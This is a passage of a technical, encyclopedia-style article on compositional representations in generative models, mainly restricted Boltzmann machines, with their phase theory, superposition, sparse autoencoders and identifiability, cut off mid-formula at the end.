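# Compositional representations in generative models: how they are recognised and what they let us understand

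## Generative models and what it means for a representation to be made of parts

A machine-learning model has a compositional representation of its data if it encodes each example as a combination of reusable parts. For example, a model of handwritten digits might encode every digit as a handful of pen strokes and draw new digits by recombining the same strokes. The idea belongs to the study of generative models, which learn the probability distribution of their data and can produce new examples from it. Compositional representations are attractive mainly because a person who understood a few hundred parts could account for an enormous number of outputs, provided the model really uses those parts. Statistical physicists worked out the idea most exactly for a small two-layer network, the restricted Boltzmann machine. Researchers now also study it in language models and image generators.

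### What a generative model learns

A dataset contains a finite number of examples drawn from an unknown distribution. Each complete example, such as an image, a protein sequence or a snapshot of neural activity, is a configuration. A generative model defines its own distribution over all possible configurations, and training adjusts the model's parameters to bring this distribution close to the data distribution. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the standard measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log p_data(x) − log p_model(x) over the data. The first term does not depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average log-probability that the model assigns to the data, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

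The probabilities of all configurations must add up to one, which is difficult to ensure when there are so many. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible configurations, about 10^236. Energy-based models assign each configuration a number, its energy, and make its probability proportional to exp(−energy). Turning these values into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over every configuration, which usually has too many terms to compute. Autoregressive models avoid this sum by multiplying together the probabilities of each piece of data given the pieces before it.

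Maximum likelihood training scores a model by the probability it gives to the training data. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, points out that this score leaves open how the model should treat examples outside the training set. By this standard, even a model that can only copy its training examples succeeds. Pham trained image generators on growing subsets of several image collections. With little data, the models returned copies of training images. With more, they also produced blends that matched no training image, and with still more, they produced mostly new images.

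Good outputs also don't reveal the model's representation, which is the pattern of internal activity it assigns to a configuration. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by selecting the ones they liked over many generations. Kumar and colleagues made the other by taking a network with the same layout and random weights and training it by gradient descent to copy the skull. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network builds the skull from irregular patches that become symmetric only in the last layer. Varying one weight of the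 bred network can change the height of the mouth without disrupting the rest of the picture, while varying a weight of the trained network distorts the whole picture. The comparison is limited because each network draws a single image, so neither has learned a distribution over many images.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a network of four noisy units with feedback to a chain without feedback. The two respond to every input with exactly the same probabilities, so no test of behaviour at their response delay can tell them apart. A recording from one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

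In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained networks of the same design on moves from Othello and three simplified variants. In every case, they could read the state of the board from the network's activity. When they altered the activity to encode a different board, the network's predictions matched the new board less well with each simplification of the rules. A model can therefore contain information that an observer can read but cannot use to steer it.

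### The restricted Boltzmann machine

Paul Smolensky proposed the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) in 1986, and Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators made it popular in the 2000s. It has two layers. The visible units v₁, v₂, … hold the data, for instance one unit per pixel, and the hidden units h₁, h₂, … hold the representation. Every connection runs between a visible unit and a hidden unit. The word "restricted" refers to the lack of connections within a layer. Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, write the energy of a joint state of the two layers as

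E(v, h) = − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ vᵢ hⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢ vᵢ + Σⱼ Uⱼ(hⱼ)

and its probability as P(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h)) / Z, where Z is the normalising constant. The weight wᵢⱼ connects visible unit i to hidden unit j, and a positive weight makes it more likely that the two are active together. The field gᵢ sets how readily visible unit i switches on by itself. The potential Uⱼ determines which values hidden unit j can take and how much energy each value costs.

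For a given configuration v, hidden unit j receives the input

Iⱼ(v) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ vᵢ

which measures how well the configuration matches the unit's weights. The activation function gives the unit's most likely value for each input, and its shape follows from the potential. A quadratic potential, h²/2, makes the unit linear, with h = I. A Bernoulli unit takes only the values 0 and 1 and switches on when the input passes a threshold. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) stays silent below a threshold θ and takes the value I − θ above it.

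Because units within a layer have no connections to each other, an RBM can generate data by a simple alternation:

1. Start from any visible configuration and compute the input to every hidden unit.
2. Draw a value for each hidden unit separately, with probability proportional to exp(−Uⱼ(hⱼ) + hⱼIⱼ).
3. Compute the input that each visible unit receives back through the same weights, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ, add the field gᵢ, and draw a value for each visible unit separately.
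4. Return to the first step.

After enough rounds, the visible configurations follow the model's distribution. The same weights are used in both directions, so a hidden unit that responds to a certain pattern of pixels also makes that pattern more likely when it is active. That pattern is the unit's feature.

Summing over all states of the hidden layer gives the probability of a visible configuration alone, the marginal distribution:

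P(v) = (1/Z) · exp(Σᵢ gᵢ vᵢ) · Πⱼ exp(Γⱼ(Iⱼ(v)))

with Γⱼ(I) = log ∫ exp(−Uⱼ(h) + hI) dh. Apart from the fields, the probability is a product with one factor per hidden unit, and each factor depends on the configuration only through that unit's input. The logarithm of the probability is then a sum with one term per hidden unit. The slope of Γⱼ at a given input equals the unit's average activity at that input. This is the reason RBMs suit the study of parts: anyone can compute exactly how much each hidden unit contributes to the log-probability of an image, up to the constant Z that all images share.

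The choice of potential affects which interactions the model can represent and whether a single hidden unit's weights have meaning. For linear units, Γⱼ(I) is I²/2 plus a constant, and the model reduces to one with interactions only between pairs of visible units. Rotating the weights, which replaces the hidden units with mixtures of one another, then leaves P(v) unchanged. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, conclude that the weights of a single linear unit have no meaning on their own. Nonlinear units generally break this symmetry and allow interactions among three or more visible units.

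RBMs are trained by maximum likelihood. The update for each weight wᵢⱼ is the average, over the data, of vᵢ times the mean activity of hidden unit j, minus the same average over samples from the model. Learning stops when the two averages are equal. Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi (2025), in *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, note that an RBM with binary units can approximate any distribution over its visible units if the hidden layer is large enough. Two RBMs can therefore both fit the data closely but use their hidden layers in very different ways.

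### Prototypical, intricate and compositional representations

Several older methods fix a statistical property of the representation in advance. Principal component analysis makes the components uncorrelated, independent component analysis makes them as independent as possible, and sparse dictionaries allow only a few to be active. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) imposes no such constraint on its hidden layer, and Tubiana and colleagues distinguish three forms its representation can take.

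In a prototypical representation, about one hidden unit is strongly active at a time, and its weights depict a whole typical example, much like the centre of a cluster. In an intricate representation, nearly all hidden units are weakly active for every configuration, and configurations differ by slight changes in all of them. The hidden layer as a whole can carry a great deal of information, but no unit has a simple interpretation. In a compositional representation, each configuration strongly activates several of the many hidden units. Each unit's feature is a part, meaning that it covers a limited aspect of a configuration and recurs in many configurations. New combinations of these units produce new configurations.

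Suppose each drawing in a set contains exactly four different strokes from a stock of twelve, and each stroke covers five pixels that no other stroke touches. The twelve strokes cover 60 pixels in total, and there are 495 possible drawings.

A compositional RBM needs twelve hidden ReLU units, one per stroke. In this example, each unit has a threshold of 4 and connects only to the five pixels of its own stroke, each with a weight of 2. When the stroke is present, the unit's input is 10 and its most likely activity is 6; when the stroke is absent, both are 0. Every pixel has a field of −4.2, so a pixel on an active stroke receives 6 × 2 − 4.2 = 7.8 and is almost certainly black, while a pixel on an inactive stroke receives −4.2 and is black about 1.5% of the time. If one pixel of a stroke is missing, the unit's input falls to 8 and its most likely activity to 4, and the next update of the visible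 units restores the missing pixel with a probability of about 98%. With these numbers, the model draws slightly fewer than four strokes on average.

A prototypical RBM for the same data has one hidden unit per drawing, with a weight of 2 to each of that drawing's 20 pixels. The matching drawing gives the unit an input of 40, but 32 other drawings share three of the four strokes and give it an input of 30, so its threshold has to lie between 30 and 40. If the training set contains only 200 of the 495 drawings, the model ends up with 200 units and none for the other 295 drawings. Each stroke appears about 67 times in that training set, so the compositional model can learn the strokes and generate the missing drawings.

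Rotating the twelve stroke units produces the intricate case, in which each new unit has positive and negative weights of various sizes to all 60 pixels. A drawing that gave four inputs of 10 and eight of 0 now gives twelve inputs with a typical size of about 6, positive or negative. The opposite rotation recovers the strokes, so no information is lost. If the units are linear, the two versions assign exactly the same probability to every drawing, but a person who inspected the units one by one would find strokes in one version and what looks like noise in the other.

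| | Prototypical | Compositional | Intricate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 495 | 12 | 12 |
| Strongly active per drawing | 1 | 4 | none; all weakly active |
| Pixels connected to each unit | 20 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| What one unit's weights show | a whole drawing | one stroke | a mixture of all strokes |
| Extra units for a thirteenth stroke | 220 | 1 | 1 |

Training on real data can produce a representation close to the one described in the compositional column. Tubiana and Monasson trained an RBM with 400 hidden ReLU units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each hidden unit's weights typically cover a small area of the image and resemble an elementary stroke. When the model generates a digit, about 240 hidden units are silent, about 20 are strongly active, and the rest are weakly active. Many of the generated digits do not occur in the training set but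 closely match digits in a separate test set.

The three forms are regimes that can mix, so a single RBM can contain some units that act as parts and others that act as prototypes. The regime depends on the data as well as the model. Tubiana and colleagues observe that forcing an RBM to use few connections makes it fit noticeably worse when examples cluster around a few typical cases, but barely affects the fit on other data. The section "Theory: when a model settles into combining many parts" covers the conditions that push a model into one regime or another.

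### Three claims about compositional representations

Tubiana and colleagues credit the compositional form with three advantages. First, the same hidden unit is active in very different configurations, so the model can capture a regularity they share, whereas a prototype covers only one region of the data. Second, each configuration has only a few strong units, so a person can see from their weights how they produce it. Third, once someone has worked out what a unit's weights mean, activating that unit should yield configurations with the corresponding property. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, applied this idea to 20 families of proteins and turned selected hidden units up or down to design new sequences, whose properties were still only predictions.

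Sharing, legibility and control are claims about what a compositional representation makes possible, and each needs its own test. Sharing fails if a unit is active in many configurations for unrelated reasons. Legibility fails if the description a person derives from the weights does not predict when the unit will be active in new data. Control fails if activating the unit leaves the intended property unchanged or also changes many others. In the Othello experiments of Brodjian and colleagues, the information was easy to read in every network but hard to use for control in some, which is a reason not to infer one of these properties from another.

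### Independence, sparsity and superposition

Parts need not be statistically independent, so a test for independence can miss a good set of parts. In the invented example, every drawing contains exactly four strokes, so the presence of one stroke lowers the chance of any other from 33% to 27%. The compositional RBM described above draws its strokes independently, because its units share no pixels, so it sometimes produces two strokes or six. Adding weights through which active units suppress the others would keep the number closer to four. The strokes would then no longer be independent, but they would be just as reusable. Real parts often depend on each other far more strongly, as wheels and windscreens do in photographs of cars.

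A compositional representation requires several features to be active at once and the same features to recur in other combinations. Sparsity, meaning that few units are active or few weights are nonzero, does not guarantee this either. In the example, the prototypical model has the sparsest activity, with one active unit out of 495, but it does not combine features. An RBM with 60 hidden units, each connected to a single pixel, would have very sparse weights, but its units would only copy the pixels and would contain no information about which pixels belong together.

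Superposition means storing more features than there are units. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes it from composition using older examples from neuroscience, in which binary neurons encode coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A local code uses one neuron per object, so it needs sixteen. A compositional code uses one neuron per colour and one per shape, so it needs eight, and two of them are active for each object. A dense code assigns each object its own arbitrary pattern over four neurons, which have sixteen possible patterns. The dense code uses the fewest neurons, but none of them represents "green" or "square", and a later layer cannot in general pick out all green objects with a weighted sum.

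Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same resource, the activation patterns available to a layer. A layer of m binary neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2^n patterns to tell the combinations apart, so it can hold at most m features. If the features never combine, it can hold up to 2^m. Composition and superposition can coexist when only a few features are active at once, because most combinations then never occur and the model can use the spare patterns to store more features. A green square might then activate neurons A and B for "green" and D and E for "square", with each neuron also taking part in other features. This representation is still compositional, but each part corresponds to a direction, a fixed combination of neurons, so a search through single neurons will not find it.

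Superposition also differs from the intricate form. The rotated RBM above has twelve units for twelve strokes, so it has no superposition, and a rotation is enough to recover the parts. When there are more features than units, no rotation can give each feature its own unit.

Being able to read a property out of a model does not establish that the property is one of the model's parts. In the local code for the coloured shapes, a weighted sum of neurons can detect "red" perfectly by adding up the neurons for all red objects, even though the code has features only for whole objects and none for red.

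### Transformers, diffusion models and sparse autoencoders

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's activity in terms of the residual stream, which at each token is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer applies a linear map to this sum to get its input, then adds its output to the sum. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. As with the linear RBM, one could rotate the space and adjust the matrices around it without changing the model's behaviour, so individual coordinates have no special status and a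 feature is a direction in the space. Dimensions are also scarce, since one layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues expect layers to communicate in superposition.

Diffusion models generate images and other data by removing noise. A fixed forward process adds a little random noise to a training image at each step until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse this process. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Lai and colleagues describe how coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. The model's internal activity changes from one noise level to the next, so no single hidden layer holds the representation of the finished image, and a part that is visible at one level may be absent at another.

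A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activity of a first one to find its features. It converts an activity vector a with d dimensions into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for describing such features in words, gives the standard equations as z = f(W_enc a + b_enc) and â = W_dec z + b_dec, where â is the rebuilt vector. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the first network's activity space and represents one candidate feature, and the matching entry of z gives its strength. Training minimises the difference between a and â plus a penalty on the activity in z. Because z is longer than a, an SAE can represent more features than the first network has dimensions, as superposition requires. Unlike the hidden units of an RBM, these features play no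 role in generating the data, since researchers fit them afterwards to a model that already works. The penalty also pushes the SAE towards a sparse description whether or not the model itself works with parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a low training loss does not make the features interpretable, and that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

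## Theory: when a model settles into combining many parts

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) can have prototypical, intricate or compositional representations. Which type a trained RBM has depends largely on general properties of its weights, such as their size and how many are nonzero, and on the number and type of its hidden units. Tubiana and Monasson analysed this dependence for RBMs with random weights, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. They found that sparse weights allow many hidden units to be strongly active together, and that the number of active units is inversely proportional to the fraction of nonzero weights.

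### How hidden units excite and inhibit each other

The hidden units of an RBM have no direct connections, but they affect each other through the visible units they share. Tubiana and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two hidden units, visible units with values −1 and +1, and no fields. An activity of h costs each hidden unit an energy of h²/2 + θ|h|. Summing over the two states of visible unit i adds log cosh(wᵢ₁h₁ + wᵢ₂h₂) to log P(h₁, h₂), apart from a constant. For small x, log cosh x is close to x²/2 − x⁴/12, which gives

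log P(h₁, h₂) ≈ Σⱼ [ −½hⱼ² − θ|hⱼ| + ½(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ²)hⱼ² − (1/12)(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ⁴)hⱼ⁴ ] + (Σᵢ wᵢ₁wᵢ₂)h₁h₂ − ½(Σᵢ wᵢ₁²wᵢ₂²)h₁²h₂² + constant

This version omits two terms, in h₁³h₂ and h₁h₂³, that can have either sign. The term ½(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ²)hⱼ² is self-excitation. An active hidden unit aligns the visible units with its weights, and the aligned visible units then support its activity. The last term before the constant is cross-inhibition, which makes both hidden units less likely to be strongly active at once. Cross-inhibition arises because a visible unit has only two states, so once one hidden unit has determined that state, a second one pushing in the same direction has little further effect.

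Suppose a fraction p of the weights are nonzero, each of size W/√N, where N is the number of visible units. Each hidden unit then has pN nonzero weights, so its self-excitation is of order pW². Two hidden units share about p²N visible units, so the cross-inhibition between them is of order p²W⁴/N. Halving p therefore halves the self-excitation but divides the cross-inhibition by four. In a 784-pixel image with p = 0.1, each hidden unit connects to about 78 pixels and shares about 8 of them with any other hidden unit. With p = 0.05, it connects to about 39 and shares about 2.

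These estimates also indicate how many units can be active together. The h⁴ term stops an active unit's growth when h² is of order N/W². The unit then inhibits a second unit with a strength of order p times that second unit's self-excitation. Roughly 1/p units can therefore be active before their combined inhibition cancels the self-excitation of the next one.

Tubiana and colleagues use the expansion to explain the three kinds of representation. If self-excitation and cross-inhibition are both strong, one unit suppresses all others, making the representation prototypical. If cross-inhibition dominates, all units stay weakly active, making the representation intricate. If self-excitation is strong and cross-inhibition is weak, the representation is compositional. The expansion holds only for small weights and activities, but hidden units in trained models can be very active.

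### Random weights and three phases

Tubiana and Monasson replaced the expansion with a calculation for very large RBMs. Their model has N visible units with values 0 and 1, M hidden ReLU units, and a fixed ratio α = M/N. Each weight is drawn independently and equals +1/√N with probability p/2, −1/√N with probability p/2, and 0 with probability 1 − p. All visible units have the same field g, and all hidden units have the same threshold θ.

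Tubiana and Monasson calculate the lowest energy that such a model typically reaches, using the replica method to average over all possible random weights. They take n copies of the model with the same weights, average over the weights, and then let n go to zero. They also assume that all pairs of copies are statistically alike. Since the method is not a rigorous proof, they compared the results with 7,500 simulations of models with 10,000 visible units, and the two agreed closely.

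If a visible configuration contains a hidden unit's feature, the unit receives an input of m√N, where the magnetisation m does not shrink as N grows. A hidden unit whose feature is absent receives a random input that does not grow with N. L is the number of active features, meaning those whose units receive the large input. The model can be in one of three phases, depending on α, p, g and θ.

In the ferromagnetic phase, the representation is prototypical: one hidden unit is strongly active and the visible units align with its weights, as the atoms of a magnet align with each other. Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017) note in *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* that states with several strongly active units can also be stable in this phase, but their energy rises with each additional unit.

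In the spin-glass phase, named after magnets with disordered interactions, all hidden units respond weakly and incoherently, which corresponds to the intricate representation. Cocco and colleagues attribute the phase to crosstalk. The signal that a visible unit receives from the one strongly active hidden unit does not depend on N, while each of the αN others contributes about ±1/√N. These contributions have random signs, so they add up to noise of order √α, which exceeds the signal if the hidden layer is too large. The same transition occurs in the Hopfield model, a classic model of memory that is equivalent to an RBM with linear hidden units. According to Di Sarra and colleagues, the model fails to retrieve its stored patterns when their number exceeds about 0.14 N.

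The compositional phase appears between these two when p is small. The number of strongly active hidden units is then much larger than one but much smaller than M. Because there are many possible choices of active units, the model has a very large number of low-energy states.

### Four conditions for the compositional phase

Sparse weights are the first requirement, for the reason given above: active features must not overlap too much.

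The model must also have a low effective temperature, meaning that it rarely leaves its low-energy states. An RBM has no adjustable temperature, but enlarging all its weights has the same effect as cooling it, provided the fields and thresholds are scaled to match. Tubiana and Monasson estimate the effective temperature as T = p/W₂, where W₂ is the sum of a hidden unit's squared weights, averaged over all hidden units. The strongly active units together send each visible unit a signal of order p, so T must be well below p, or equivalently W₂ must be well above 1. In their RBMs trained on handwritten digits, W₂ was typically about 7. With p near 0.1, T is about 0.014.

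The third condition is a threshold that silences the hidden units whose features are absent. If a fraction q of the visible units are on, the random input to these hidden units has a standard deviation of √(pq). Their mean squared activity r, which determines the strength of the crosstalk, is

r = pq/(1 − C)² · H(θ/√(pq))

where C measures how strongly the visible units respond to their inputs, and H(x) is the average of (z − x)² over a standard normal variable z, counting only values of z above x. The function H falls quickly. If q and C stay the same, a threshold of one standard deviation reduces r to about 15% of its value at θ = 0, and a threshold of two standard deviations reduces it to about 1%. Raising θ therefore allows a hidden layer of any size relative to the visible layer.

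Linear units have no such threshold. Tubiana and Monasson estimate from earlier work that, with 784 visible units and p = 0.1, linear units could combine features only up to α of about 0.0002. That corresponds to less than one hidden unit, while the RBM they trained on digits had 400.

Finally, the fields on the visible units must be of order p, the same size as the signal from the active hidden units. They keep the right fraction of visible units on. If the fields are too strong, the model enters the ferromagnetic phase, and if they are too weak, it enters the spin-glass phase.

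### Why the number of active features grows as ℓ/p

Suppose that L hidden units are strongly active, all with magnetisation m, and that the threshold silences the rest. Tubiana and Monasson's formula for the energy per visible unit then reduces to

E/N = −½Lm² − gq

The first term is the energy gained from the active hidden units. With a negative field, the second term is the cost of switching visible units on. A hidden unit has about pN/2 positive weights, so m can be at most p/2. We can therefore write m = (p/2)m̃, where m̃ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how completely the configuration matches each active feature. Writing the field as g = p·g̃ and the number of active units as L = ℓ/p gives

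E/(Np) = −ℓm̃²/8 − g̃q

The quantity ℓ = Lp is the average number of active hidden units connected to one visible unit. When p is small, the number of these connections per visible unit follows a Poisson distribution with mean ℓ, and on average half of them are positive. As a result, m̃ and q depend on ℓ and g̃ but not on p. The right-hand side then has its minimum at the same value ℓ* for every small p. At this minimum, L = ℓ*/p hidden units are active.

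The minimum exists because active features conflict. One feature may require a pixel to be black while another requires it to be white, and such conflicts become more common as ℓ grows. With a weak negative field, m̃ falls from 1 near ℓ = 0 to about 0.67 at ℓ = 1 and 0.52 at ℓ = 2. Each additional active unit therefore lowers the energy by less, while switching on more visible units keeps raising it. For example, with g̃ = −0.15 the minimum is near ℓ = 1.4, where m̃ is about 0.60 and about 31% of the visible units are on. This corresponds to 14 active units at p = 0.1 and 28 at p = 0.05.

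The same energy curve distinguishes the phases. In the ferromagnetic phase, the energy rises steadily with ℓ, so ℓ* = 0. In the spin-glass phase, m̃ is zero and the energy does not depend on ℓ.

### The test on handwritten digits

Tubiana and Monasson tested the theory on MNIST, after converting its 60,000 training images to black and white. The weights in the digit RBM described in the previous section all started with the same absolute value, so p was 1. Although nothing in the training objective rewarded sparse weights, p fell to about 0.1 over 200 passes through the data, while the remaining weights grew.

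With p near 0.1 and about 20 active strokes per generated digit, ℓ is about 20 × 0.1 = 2. If ℓ stays the same, halving p to 0.05 should double the number of active strokes to about 40.

To vary p, Tubiana and Monasson trained about 100 more RBMs with penalties on the weights. The usual penalty, proportional to the sum of absolute weights, left some hidden units almost unaffected and disconnected others completely. They therefore also used penalties that grow with a unit's total weight, which made the units more alike. Cocco and colleagues report that L followed the predicted 1/p law over a tenfold range of p.

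The law holds more reliably than any single value of ℓ. Across the penalised RBMs, the average ℓ reached only about 1.5, so one with p = 0.05 would have at most 30 active strokes instead of 40. The penalty may not be the only reason for the difference, because these RBMs were also trained with a different algorithm. The first RBM's algorithm is known to become inaccurate late in training.

The theory also predicts that m̃ falls as ℓ rises. The trained RBMs showed this trend, but their values of m̃ did not match the predicted ones. Part of the discrepancy came from the assumption that all pixels have equally sparse weights. In the trained RBMs, pixels at the edge of the image connect to few hidden units and pixels at the centre connect to many. When Tubiana and Monasson gave each pixel its own sparsity, with a distribution fitted to the trained RBMs, the predictions agreed well with the observed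 values.

They also compared configurations that share only some of their active hidden units. In theory, as two configurations share fewer of these units, the distance between them rises smoothly from zero to 2q(1 − q) per pixel, the value for unrelated images. About 13% of MNIST pixels are black, so the maximum is about 180 pixels per image. The trained RBMs followed the predicted curve closely. While generating a series of images, they can turn one digit into another by replacing a few strokes at a time, passing through well-drawn but ambiguous shapes. A Hopfield model has to jump between separate deep energy minima, which is much slower.

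These comparisons are not entirely independent of the data, since Tubiana and Monasson chose g to reproduce the fraction of black pixels and set θ using the largest ℓ they had observed. Using a single value for each is also a considerable simplification. In the trained RBMs, the rescaled fields g̃ had an average of −0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.40, a range that covers all three phases of the random model, and the thresholds varied just as widely.

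Another difference is that the theory takes N to infinity before making p small, which separates strong from weak inputs completely. In a random RBM with 784 visible units and p = 0.1, a perfectly matched feature gives an input of 1.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.11 when 13% of the pixels are black, so the separation is clear but finite. In the trained RBM, the activities ranged widely from weak to very strong.

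### Weights with structure

Tubiana and colleagues point out that the analysis of random RBMs shows that sparse weights are sufficient for a compositional phase, given the other conditions, but not necessary. Correlated weights could produce a similar set of low-energy states. Sparse weights emerged on their own with the digits, but when Tubiana and colleagues trained an RBM on simulated proteins without a penalty, the weights stayed dense and the representation was intricate.

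Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2018), in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics*, object to the assumption of independent random weights, because learning creates correlations between them. They instead write the weight matrix as a few strong modes plus random noise:

wᵢⱼ = Σₐ sₐ uᵢᵃ vⱼᵃ + noise

Each mode a has strength sₐ and combines a pattern u over the visible units with a pattern v over the hidden units. The model has a paramagnetic phase, in which no mode is active, a spin-glass phase and a ferromagnetic phase. Without fields and with little noise, it leaves the paramagnetic phase when the largest sₐ exceeds 1.

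Whether several modes can be active together depends on how the entries of the patterns u and v are distributed. If the entries are Gaussian, an active mode has to satisfy

sₐ²(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) = 1

where q₁ and q₂ measure how strongly the visible and hidden units are ordered and are the same for all modes. Two modes of different strength cannot both satisfy this equation, so only one is active, and only the strongest mode is stable. Distributions with heavier tails, meaning more entries near zero and a few large ones, give each mode its own pair of values and allow combinations. Decelle and colleagues measure this by the kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian. The Laplace distribution, with a kurtosis of 6, leads to a compositional phase. So does a distribution in which fewer than a third of the entries differ from zero and these all have the same size. In this case, single-mode states are unstable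 at every temperature.

Sparsity therefore favours combinations in this theory too, but the model combines modes, and one mode can involve all the hidden units. Decelle and colleagues describe this as dual to the compositional phase of Tubiana and Monasson. An RBM that combines several modes may not have hidden units that a person can interpret one by one.

Decelle and colleagues found only partial support for their theory in experiments. An RBM with 100 hidden units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images, developed modes with a kurtosis above the Gaussian value, as the theory requires. In other cases, they found no stable pattern, and the kurtosis fluctuated around that value. They suspect that the biases of the hidden units, which their theory largely neglects, are responsible.

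In the same analysis, an RBM starts training in the paramagnetic phase with small weights. The first modes to grow match the main directions of variation in the data. More modes then become active and interact, and the RBM enters the ferromagnetic phase, where it settles close to the boundary. *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (2020) therefore recommends giving the initial random weights a small variance, because large weights would start the model in the spin-glass phase, whose energy minima are unrelated to the modes.

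Replica calculations can also treat trained weights directly. *Fundamental operating regimes, hyper-parameter fine-tuning and glassiness* (Fachechi, Agliari and colleagues, 2024) does this for RBMs with linear hidden units that learn from noisy copies of a single pattern. The relative number of weights and the strength of the penalty on them determine which of several regimes the trained model enters. For some values of these two quantities, the assumption that all replicas are alike fails. Because the data have only one underlying pattern, the model has no others to combine it with.

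### Other activation functions and competing modules

Tubiana and Monasson saw no qualitative difference between ReLU and binary hidden units in their numerical experiments. They thought activation functions that grow faster than their input might lead to different features. In *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, di Sarra and Roudi (2026) studied one such function, the exponential, along with linear, step and ReLU functions. They asked how strongly groups of visible units interact when the weights are random and Gaussian, but did not calculate phases.

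With step and ReLU units, the interactions within a group of visible units usually become weaker as the group grows. With exponential units, adding one more visible unit to the group multiplies the expected interaction by ⟨eʷ⟩ − 1, where the brackets denote an average over the weights. For Gaussian weights with mean w₀ and variance σ², this factor is greater than 1 when w₀ + σ²/2 exceeds log 2 (about 0.69). Larger groups then interact more strongly than smaller ones.

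Di Sarra and Roudi conclude that distributions with strong interactions among large groups of variables are rare and hard to learn for RBMs with Gaussian weights, unless the hidden units are exponential. This matters for learning parts because a stroke that is either entirely present or entirely absent involves many pixels at once. Their result is consistent with the digit experiment, in which ReLU units learned strokes, because the trained weights there were sparse, while Gaussian weights are dense. It does not show whether exponential units would learn parts or whole prototypes.

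A model without sparse weights can also separate a mixture into its components if its architecture makes the components compete. *Classifications in modular restricted Boltzmann machines* (Agliari, Lepre and Roscani, 2026) connects several RBMs, called modules, through their linear hidden units. All modules store the same dense patterns, and the connections between modules make it unlikely that two of them retrieve the same pattern. When every module receives the same mixture of patterns, each can settle on a different component.

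Agliari and colleagues trained the modules on noisy examples with known labels. For the simpler task, in which each module receives an example of a different pattern, they proved that weights equal to the average example of each class stay nearly unchanged under further training. Training from zero or random weights also led to these averages. They have no such proof for mixtures, but the same weights worked in simulations. The method requires one module for each component of the mixture, so the designer must decide in advance how many components the model can separate. Each component is a complete pattern over all the visible units, unlike the localised strokes of the digit model.

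## Theory: when only one set of parts fits the data

A model can split its data into parts that are easy to interpret, even though completely different parts would fit the data equally well. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow no other, apart from trivial changes such as the order, scale or sign of the parts. Since the 1990s, researchers have proved that several kinds of decomposition are identifiable, each time by restricting the parts, their statistics or the way they combine.

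### Two local parts or two global patterns

Take a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) with four visible units, each 0 or 1, and two quadratic hidden units. Without fields, log P(v) equals ½(I₁² + I₂²) plus a constant, where I₁ and I₂ are the inputs to the hidden units. Multiplying out the squares gives the coupling between visible units i and k:

Jᵢₖ = wᵢ₁wₖ₁ + wᵢ₂wₖ₂

Suppose the hidden units have the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Then J₁₂ and J₃₄ equal 1, and the couplings between the two pairs equal 0. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1)/√2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/√2 give the same couplings, since J₁₂ and J₃₄ are ½ + ½ = 1 and the couplings between the pairs are ½ − ½ = 0.

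Someone who inspected the first RBM would find two separate pairs of pixels, and in the second they would find an overall brightness and a contrast between the two halves. Yet each of the 16 configurations has the same probability under both RBMs, so we could not tell them apart with any amount of data. The second set of weights is the first one rotated by 45 degrees, and rotating by any other angle would also give the same probabilities.

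With non-quadratic hidden units, the two sets of weights are no longer equivalent. For v = (1, 1, 1, 1), the inputs are 2 and 2 with the local weights, and 2√2 and 0 with the global ones. The squared inputs sum to 8 in both cases, but the fourth powers sum to 32 and 64. So if a hidden unit's contribution to log P(v) includes a fourth power of its input, the two RBMs define different distributions.

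For example, a hidden unit that takes the values −1 and +1 contributes log cosh I, whose expansion includes a fourth power. The ratio

P(1,1,1,1) · P(0,0,0,0) / [P(1,1,0,0) · P(0,0,1,1)]

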